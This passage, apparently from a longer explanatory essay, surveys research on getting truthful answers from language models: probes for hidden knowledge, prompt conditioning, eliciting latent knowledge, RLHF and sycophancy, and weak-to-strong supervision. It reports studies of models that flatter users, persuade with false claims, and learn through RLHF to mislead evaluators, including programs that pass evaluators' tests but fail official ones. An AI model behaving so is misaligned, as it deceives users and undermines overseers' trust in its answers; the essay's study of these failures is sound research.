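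If the scores reflect real prediction, this is the strongest evidence so far that a model can exceed individual experts on questions whose answers weren't in its text. But the experts answered alone, and a majority vote among them might do better. The task is also easier than making a discovery, because somebody has already chosen the experiment and narrowed the possible results to two.

### Models that have read only old text

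One way to keep answers out of a model's training text is to train it only on text from before anyone knew them. Telling a modern model to pretend that it lives in 1930 isn't a good substitute because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge that is only indirectly related to the question.

Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on historical text. One of the largest of these models is talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026), which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Its developers also trained a counterpart on modern text, with the same design and the same amount of computation (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b* model page). Comparing the two can help show whether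 a failure comes from the old text or from the limits of a model that size.

The main tests so far have measured what these models don't know. Levine and colleagues gave talkie descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated how surprising the text was to the model. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, surprise rises sharply for events after 1930, peaks for those in the 1950s and 1960s, then levels off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a similar rise around the cut-off dates of its own historical models.

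These results suggest that the models lack most later knowledge, as any test of discovery would require. They don't show whether a model could make a discovery, since nobody could have deduced the wars and elections of later decades from the text available in 1930.

Some later knowledge can still get into the training data. A new edition of an old book may contain modern additions, and modern text-recognition software can insert recent facts when it reads a scanned page. To avoid the second problem, talkie's developers used older recognition software, which makes more mistakes. The Decoder reports that, for the same amount of computation, training on its raw output gave 30% of the performance of training on text that people had transcribed, or 70% after some automatic cleaning. The developers also trained the version of talkie that answers questions partly on another language model's judgments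 of its answers, which could pass on modern ideas.

A correct answer about a later discovery might still come from a source in the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* warns that text from after the cut-off can leak into that data and explain correct answers about later events. An old source may also have been right before most people agreed. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists didn't accept this until the 1960s. If a model trained on text from before 1931 gave Wegener's theory a higher probability than geologists did in 1930, it would be more accurate than most of its sources, but not more accurate than Wegener.

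To beat its best source, the model would have to suggest something that nobody had written by 1930 but the evidence of the time supported. The questions would also need careful wording, because asking whether Africa and South America were once joined gives the model part of Wegener's idea.

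## The gap between what a model has inferred and what it says

A model may infer that reversed letters aren't a sign of dyslexia but still repeat the myth, because it is predicting what a mistaken person would write. A model can also fail to state a fact because the question doesn't elicit it. For example, some models can answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club when asked about Oasis, but can't answer which famous band played its first gig there.

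In both cases the fact is already in the model, so a developer might get it out without training the model towards a new goal. One way is to prompt the model to write as a better-informed author would. The other is to read the fact from the model's internal activity instead of its answer.

### How much models leave unstated

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured the gap in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then paired every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one and computed

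*K* = pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher / all pairs

The ranking can come from the model's output, such as how likely it is to give each answer, or from a probe that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is correct. If the probe gives a higher *K* than every ranking based on output, the researchers say that the model has hidden knowledge.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. For Google's Gemma 2 model, the two rankings looked like this:

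| Answer | Probability that the model gives it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 76.1% | 0.024 |
| Volvo (right) | 1.2% | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.1% | 0.065 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities rank "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so *K* is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

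The probe did better than the best output-based ranking for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best output-based ranking came from asking the model whether a proposed answer was true, so part of the gap is between giving an answer and recognizing one.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts, so no vote among those samples could have recovered it. When the models answered once, choosing the most likely token at each step, they were right 21.2% of the time. Taking a majority vote among the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.0%, and choosing the answer the probe ranked highest raised it to 23.7%. The probe would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but adding the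 right answer requires already knowing it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, later tested much stronger models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. They count it as *known* only if the model also correctly answers four separate questions, two in each direction and with different wordings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering helped the models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

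The definitions make this gap larger than it would be for a single question. A model that passed each question 90% of the time, with independent failures, would pass all four for only 66% of facts. But the definitions don't explain why models recalled rare facts so much less often. The best models encoded rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, yet the difference in recall was often more than 25 points. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out knowledge that seems reachable only with a probe.

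Strict marking can also exaggerate the gap. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 32.3% to 46.0% by restricting its output to unique written forms of the answers. They think graders had been rejecting many correct answers because of their wording. Wording should matter less for the 40% gap, because a language model checked whether each of those answers meant the same as the official one.

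Most of these errors are unlike the dyslexia myth. Hardly anyone believes that BMW makes Volvo's buses, so Gemma was probably following an association with "B58" rather than copying a human mistake. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tests a case closer to the myth, using questions about cause and effect in which the evidence contradicts common sense. The causal direction that fits the evidence could be recovered from the models' internal activity, but their yes-or-no answers did not reflect it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a similar split in mathematics. Probes could detect both whether a problem had a solution and what the model would say about it, but these two signals lay along different directions in the model's internal activity.

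### Asking for a better author

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a prompt as evidence about where a text comes from. The model works out what kind of author and situation would have produced the prompt, then predicts what comes next. In the simplest case, where the model is choosing among authors, this gives

*P*(answer | prompt) = Σ *P*(author *i* | prompt) × *P*(answer | author *i*)

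Suppose that specialists write 2% of the answers about dyslexia and are right 95% of the time, while everyone else is right 24% of the time. A model with no information about the writer will be right about 25% of the time. If the prompt raises the model's probability that a specialist is writing to 90%, it will be right 88% of the time. No prompt can raise this above 95%, because the result is a weighted average of the writers' accuracy rates, as in Proposition 1. Lowering the temperature would remove the specialists' occasional mistakes, but not a mistake that most of them make.

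The authors in the sum don't have to be real. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a researcher who is starting a project and asking the model what results the researcher would have a year later. To predict the results well, the model would have to work out what the researcher would find. The best author the model considers plausible then sets the ceiling, provided the model can also predict what that author would write.

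A prompt can contain only text, and text presented as correct may be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a research group that works on the problem, it announced a full solution. The second answer looks more like a real attempt, but we can't tell from the text whether it was the best the model could do. These were single samples from a model that had already had further training, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

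Prompting a model to write as a more impressive author can backfire. Suppose a prompt introduces someone who has never been wrong about anything. A model might put the chance that such a person exists and wrote the introduction at one in a billion, and the chance that a novelist or a boaster wrote it at one in a million. The second explanation is then a thousand times more likely, so the model will continue with what a novelist or boaster imagines a genius would say.

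Prompting with a future date has the same problem. GPT-3.5 tended to write as if in the present even when told otherwise. An earlier version often judged newspaper excerpts to be fake if they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. It was also inconsistent, sometimes rejecting an article dated 2050 but accepting it when the date was 2100. Hubinger and colleagues propose labeling all training text with its date and web address, so that a developer could later ask for a reliable website's text from a future date. Gao and colleagues' experiment with web addresses supports a modest version of this proposal, since their model scored slightly higher when the questions followed the address of an invented quiz site.

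A model that is asked for something no person could have written will tend to predict what an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a request for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the most likely players would have been two grandmasters, but by 2022 they would have been computers. The AI being predicted may not be truthful, and Hubinger and colleagues worry most about AIs that would write to manipulate the reader. A weaker model would also only be guessing at what a much stronger one would write.

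They considered prompts that make an AI author less likely, for example by describing a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But the model may give some probability to a powerful AI already existing and faking the news of the disaster. Once the prompt describes something less likely than such a fake, the AI becomes the better explanation for the text. They conclude that conditioning can't safely produce anything beyond what some conceivable group of humans could do. They advise trying a series of increasingly unlikely prompts until the answers stop improving.

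There is little evidence on ordinary factual questions. One of TruthfulQA's prompts introduces a Professor Smith, who researches each answer carefully, avoids common myths and declines to comment unless he is certain. Prompting GPT-3 to be truthful mostly made its answers less committal, so this kind of prompt seems to have led the model to imitate the professor's caution more than his knowledge.

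Models also don't keep strictly to what their characters would know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) uses short scenes in which a model plays someone who missed part of what happened. In most of its replies, Mistral-Small-24B repeated speech that its character couldn't have heard, though it almost never used speech in a language that the character didn't understand. The prompt included what the character had missed, so this test is easier to fail than one about facts from training. But if models also reveal facts from training that their characters wouldn't know, a model playing an ignorant forum user might sometimes state the truth, and the limit set by the author would be looser than the formula implies.

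### Looking for a truth direction

A probe avoids the question of authorship, but it usually needs examples that people have labeled as true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Because a statement and its negation can't both be true, they searched the model's internal activity for a direction along which the two get opposite values.

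They wrote out each question twice, for instance "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's internal activity for both. From each "Yes" version they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" versions, and they did the same for "No". This stops a probe from simply detecting the last word. The probe then turns the two recordings into probabilities, *p*⁺ that "Yes" is true and *p*⁻ that "No" is true. They trained it to minimize

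[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by assigning 50% to every answer, but the second term would then add 0.25 per question. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the total is only 0.01, and with 0.9 for both it is 1.45. The formula doesn't use which answer is right, so a probe that gets everything backwards can do equally well. The researchers therefore tested each probe both ways round and reported the better accuracy.

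The experiments covered six models and ten sets of questions, but the averages exclude one model because it had been trained on nine of the sets. Probes trained without labels were right 71.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels 83.7%. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment for any tendency to favor one answer. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews was about as accurate on the other sets as probes trained on those sets, so it had detected something more general than the tone of a review.

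Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions and wrong answers. Most models weren't affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to have inferred more correct answers than it gave, though the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than imitation of the mistakes, since starting with *correct* answers had a similar effect. The questions were mostly about things like the sentiment of a review or the likely end of a story, so the experiment provides little evidence about popular myths.

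### Truth or somebody's opinion

"Do most people on the forum think so?" also has opposite answers for a statement and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this is a general problem. Take any yes-or-no property of a question and let *h* be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of

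[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

which is the lowest possible. The loss therefore can't distinguish truth from popular opinion, or from whether the question has an even number of letters.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. Many of the probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, learned to identify the added word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the researchers instead added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", the probes detected Alice's opinion.

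In a subtler test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes differed only in their random starting values, and almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have been tracking Alice's beliefs. A probe that checked whether the word "positive" appeared twice would have given the same results in the test where Alice states her opinion. In an instruction-trained model, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. Burns argued that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what different political groups, cultures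 and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text.

The objection seems right about the method, since nothing in the loss favors truth over other consistent features. But it doesn't show that models lack a representation of truth. Probes trained with labels did well throughout these experiments, and in the test with bananas and sheds, the internal activity still separated positive reviews from negative ones, though less prominently. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the weak point as the assumption that once you remove the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent feature left will be knowledge.

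### Two reporters with the same score

Labels would settle which feature to read if people could correctly label every kind of question. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical case where they can't. An AI guards a diamond and can predict what a security camera will show. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the footage, the AI has to represent the theft, but a person watching would see nothing wrong.

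Suppose we train a second part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" We use only cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would pass this training:

- The *direct translator* looks up what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer.

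People reach correct conclusions on the training questions, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. They disagree only when the evidence would fool a person. Mistakes in the labels can favor the simulator. If people label 10 of 1,000 training questions wrongly, the translator matches 990 of the labels and the simulator can match all 1,000. The blog Astral Codex Ten applies the argument to language models, arguing that training on even a perfect list of answers would not favor telling the truth over telling questioners what they believe.

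Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating is a more natural solution than simulating, since the AI has already done the work of understanding the scene, and they don't claim that training would produce the simulator. But they want a method that works even in the worst case. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person watching the footage would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without reporting what the AI had worked out.

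A developer who has read the research on dyslexia can easily detect a reporter that predicts what most people believe. They can put the question about the myth in the training set with the right answer, and that reporter will get it wrong. This test won't catch a reporter that predicts what *the developer* believes, which will answer this question correctly but repeat any myth the developer hasn't noticed.

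## Human ratings and the raters' own mistakes

Developers train most assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters who believe a false answer will reward it, so a model can score well by predicting what they believe. But ratings can also make a model more truthful than the text it learned from, because people may recognize a correct answer they wouldn't have written themselves.

### How ratings change a model's answers

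The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people two answers to the same question and record which one each person prefers. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores.

The reward model normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which can also rank chess players from the results of their games. If answers A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, then

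*P*(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A)]

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss on the raters' choices, so the best prediction matches the proportions of those choices, as it did on the forum. If 70% of raters prefer the dyslexia myth to the truth, the loss is lowest when the myth's score is higher than the truth's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

In the last step, the language model has to balance high scores against staying close to its earlier behavior. Let *π*₀(*y*) be the probability of answer *y* before this training and *π*(*y*) the probability afterwards. Training maximizes

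average score − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) ln[*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)]

The sum is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it drifts away from its starting point. The weight *β* sets how much drifting costs. Setting the derivative to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to one, gives

*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) exp[*r*(*y*)/*β*] / *Z*

where *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they do add up to one.

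Suppose the model starts by giving the true answer 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. With *β* at 0.1, training multiplies these odds by exp(−0.85/0.1), or about 0.0002. The model then gives the true answer less than 0.1% of the time, although three in ten raters preferred it.

Under the same formula, ratings can also make the model more truthful. The forum model gives the true answer 24% of the time. If 70% of raters pick the true answer when they see it next to the myth, perhaps because it comes with a good explanation, the model ends up giving it 99.9% of the time.

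| Penalty weight *β* | True answers if 70% of raters prefer the myth | True answers if 70% of raters prefer the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 24% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.08% | 99.9% |

The penalty weight, *β*, has much the same effect as temperature. When *β* is 0.1, training raises the 7-to-3 ratio of the raters' votes to the tenth power. Heavy training on ratings therefore works like a majority vote among the raters. Hiring more raters would only make the estimate of the 70% more precise.

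Ratings can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. If 60% of raters prefer a confident guess to "I don't know", a model that used to decline half the time will decline less than 2% of the time at the same penalty weight.

These figures assume that training reaches its optimum and that the reward model learns the raters' verdict on each question separately. In practice, a reward model scores answers to questions that no rater has seen, so it must rely on general features that raters like. The effect on truthfulness depends on what those features are.

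### What raters missed in 2023 and 2024

The best-known experiments on raters' mistakes used models that developers have since replaced, but the raters were probably much like today's.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from TruthfulQA and a podcast about health myths. For each one, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception, a bare correction, and a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

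Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to prefer agreement. The comparison was also harder than usual, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts. The comparison shows how raters might fare against a model that is very good at sounding right.

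Both columns of the table above therefore seem to describe real cases. People can often recognize a truth they wouldn't have written, especially when the answer explains it, but they do this less reliably when the misconception is among the hardest to spot. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be agreeable, the chosen answers became more truthful on average. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% still agreed with the user, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge chose.

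Style can mislead raters too. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet training on more ChatGPT answers didn't improve the models' accuracy on a test of factual questions, and sometimes reduced it. One model copied ChatGPT's layout for a technical explanation, with an overview followed by a numbered list of differences, but got the content completely wrong. The study didn't train models on ratings, but a reward model fitted to such ratings would learn to score confident, well-organized answers highly whether or not they were true.

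Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when models do train on this kind of reward. In one task, a model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to check a computer program and could run their own tests.

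| Task | Source of the reward | Change in answers that evaluators approved | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Ratings of general chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests for each program | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

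The share of correct answers barely rose in any of these cases. The trained models were better at inventing plausible evidence and made fewer of the obvious mistakes that had made wrong answers easy to spot. One incorrect program from a trained model passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but usually failed the first test an evaluator tried.

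Models rewarded for actual correctness did become more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, so the flaw was in the reward. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

### Agreement and persuasion in 2026

More recent work suggests that raters favor agreement less strongly than the early studies implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong. They used a language model to grade how strongly the answers in three sets of human ratings agreed with users, and to judge whether the users' claims were valid.

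| Set of ratings | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters often preferred agreeable answers most strongly when the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's raters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, but Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. The result can therefore reverse depending on who does the rating and what the developer asks them to judge.

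An earlier study by Sharma and colleagues agrees with this one more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. It analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed the preference by more than about six points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

A weak preference among raters can have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF's raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training on that preference would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35 if the answers differed in nothing else. This is an upper estimate for typical cases, because real answers differ in other ways and a preference for truth can outweigh one for agreement.

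Sycophancy also has causes other than ratings. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a description of the user before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models.

Persuasion may be the bigger problem, because models have become very good at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran experiments with nearly 7,000 participants. People rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The models shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters included four world champions and had prepared for the topics. After about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, the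 debaters who returned were still 4.1 points behind.

In another experiment with real money, a model raised charity donations by 21.3% of the available sum, while professional canvassers raised them by 6.6%.

The models' lead came largely from how much they could say. They normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy mattered much less. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

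These participants were forming opinions about policy rather than checking facts, and the models had instructions to persuade them. Raters who compare two answers are also harder to mislead than people who see only one. Even so, the results weigh against any method that relies on unaided raters to notice false claims. The persuasive effect had mostly faded five to ten months later, but raters usually judge answers immediately.

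### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A model doesn't necessarily copy every mistake in its training labels. Random mistakes can cancel out, and a capable model may not reproduce systematic ones if it already has a better understanding of the task.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using small models in place of human raters. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, and computed

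share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the larger model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

That was roughly the typical result when GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level model on 22 sets of language questions. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the figure to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor wasn't much weaker, but almost nothing from the weakest supervisors.

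The results were least encouraging on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there. Even recovering all of it would have meant predicting people's preferences accurately, which isn't the same as identifying which answers are true.

The students did copy some errors, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 60% of questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, the student must have copied wrong answers to at least 15% of the questions. A student trained on unlimited labels until it fitted them perfectly would copy all of the errors and recover none of the gap. Students often got better early in training and then worse as they fitted the labels more closely. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered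 another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues suggest that smaller models' mistakes are hard for other models to fit. They acknowledge that human mistakes may be much easier to copy, because future models will probably have detailed representations of how people behave. GPT-4's training data presumably included very little about what a GPT-2-level model gets wrong, but a great deal of text by people who believe popular myths. It also included text by people who knew the right answers to many of the test questions, which could make those answers unusually easy to elicit.

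Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show mathematically why the kind of mistake matters. For simple linear models, they split the supervisor's squared error into a part that the student is able to represent and a part that it isn't:

supervisor's error = representable part + other part

student's error = representable part + *A*

Here *A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student fully copies the part of its supervisor's mistakes that it can represent and filters out the rest, so it beats its supervisor only if the part it filters out is larger than *A*. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisor's error is 5 in two cases. The student's error is 3 when it can't represent the larger component of the supervisor's mistakes, and 6 when it can.

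By this reasoning, the dyslexia myth is a bad case, because a language model that can predict the forum can represent the myth and so could also learn it from raters. The confidence term might not help, because it strengthens whatever answer the model already favors, even if that answer is the myth.

Other theoretical work finds similar limits. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student can outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree under certain assumptions, but too much training makes it overfit to the teacher's labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that when both the original model and the weak labels are biased, mixing the two generally doesn't give the right answer, even with unlimited data.

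*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers that learn misleading associations, such as identifying cows by the grass behind them. In the paper's model, a student with enough labels always beats its teacher if unusual cases, such as a cow in a desert, make up the same proportion of the teacher's and the student's training examples. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to beat its teacher however many labels it gets.

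### Better raters and better conditions

The most obvious remedy is to hire people who know the subject. Suppose reading specialists pick the true answer about dyslexia 95% of the time and other raters pick it 30% of the time. The true answer is then picked in most comparisons if specialists make at least 31% of them, and training makes the model almost certain to give the majority's answer, even when the majority is modest.

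The specialists need the right knowledge, though. In the 2017 survey, half of the people who had taken many courses on the brain believed the myth. If the specialists were like them, the two answers would get equal scores, and the ratings would not move the model toward either one. Specialists can also share mistakes, as they did with the outdated medical guidelines.

Giving raters sources helps if they have time to use them. A quick web search was enough for the student who took TruthfulQA, but well-known myths are unusually easy to look up because other people have already debunked them. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the reading evaluators had the passage that contained the answer but still approved about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so finishing one in three minutes would require reading more than 1,000 words a minute.

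Giving raters more time doesn't fully solve the problem either. One of the two reward models for the reading task had learned from evaluators with no time limit, and the language model trained with it still became much better at misleading people. A reward model only approximates its raters' judgment, and training can exploit errors in that approximation. Training models to cite documents makes their answers easier to check, but raters still have to check them.

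Developers can also change how they use the ratings. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) starts with example answers written by unreliable supervisors. Raters compare each answer with an alternative from the model, and the one they prefer goes into the training set. The developers then retrain the model from scratch on the revised examples. This method worked better than direct preference optimization, a common way of training on comparisons, when the comparisons were unreliable, including when people short of time made them. The method limits how far a model can exploit mistaken ratings, but an answer that most raters wrongly prefer will still enter the training set.

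A more ambitious proposal is to have two models debate, each arguing for a different answer. A person who knows less than the models judges the debate, and the winner earns a reward. The judge doesn't need to know whether reversed letters are a sign of dyslexia. If one model cites teachers who often see reversed letters in dyslexic children, the other can bring up the question of how often other children reverse them, and the judge only has to see why that matters.

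Debate relies on false claims being easier to attack than to defend. The persuasion experiments don't show whether this is true, because those conversations had no opponent to point out false claims. A debate would remove the advantage of saying more, since both models could make as many claims as they liked. But the judge might then face dozens of claims and rebuttals with no time to check any of them, and a mistake that both models share would never come up.

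Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between models led to more truthful answers when the models were more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill can be useful for finding the truth when both sides have it. Wen and colleagues caution that most studies of methods for assisting raters, including debate, haven't tested those methods on the subtle, misleading errors that models learn from RLHF.

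## Training on outcomes that can be checked

GPT-3 once answered that 1241 × 123 is 14812. A hurried rater might have accepted this if it came with a confident explanation, but a calculator would have shown that it was wrong. For questions like this one, developers can replace raters with a program that checks the answers and rewards the correct ones. Researchers call this a verifiable reward.

### From raters to a checker

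Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual procedure. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with some reasoning and a final answer. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code through a set of tests. It gives a reward *r* of 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes passing attempts more probable and failing ones less probable. It tries to maximize

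*J* = average over problems of Σ *π*(*y*|*x*) *r*(*x*, *y*)

where *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to problem *x*. In other words, it maximizes the share of attempts that pass.

A common method called GRPO scores each attempt against the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

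On the forum, the loss didn't depend on which answer was true. It was lowest when the model's probability of the false answer, *p*, matched *q*, the share of people who gave it. If a checker could mark answers about dyslexia right or wrong, the average reward would be 1 − *p*, which doesn't depend on *q* and is highest when *p* is zero.

People's errors still affect where training starts. Developers sometimes penalize the model for drifting from its original version, as they do when training on human ratings. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a reward of 1 for correct answers multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that is right 24% of the time at the start ends up right 99.99% of the time, and one that starts at 1% reaches 99.6%. If the right answer starts at one in a million, it reaches only about 2%, and an answer the model never gives stays at zero.

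A checker would also reward Eve's correct answer to question 10, which loses every majority vote.

Human mistakes can still enter training through the checker. A program that compares answers with a key people wrote will reward the key's errors too, a problem that doesn't arise when the program checks against the rules of a game.

### AlphaGo Zero

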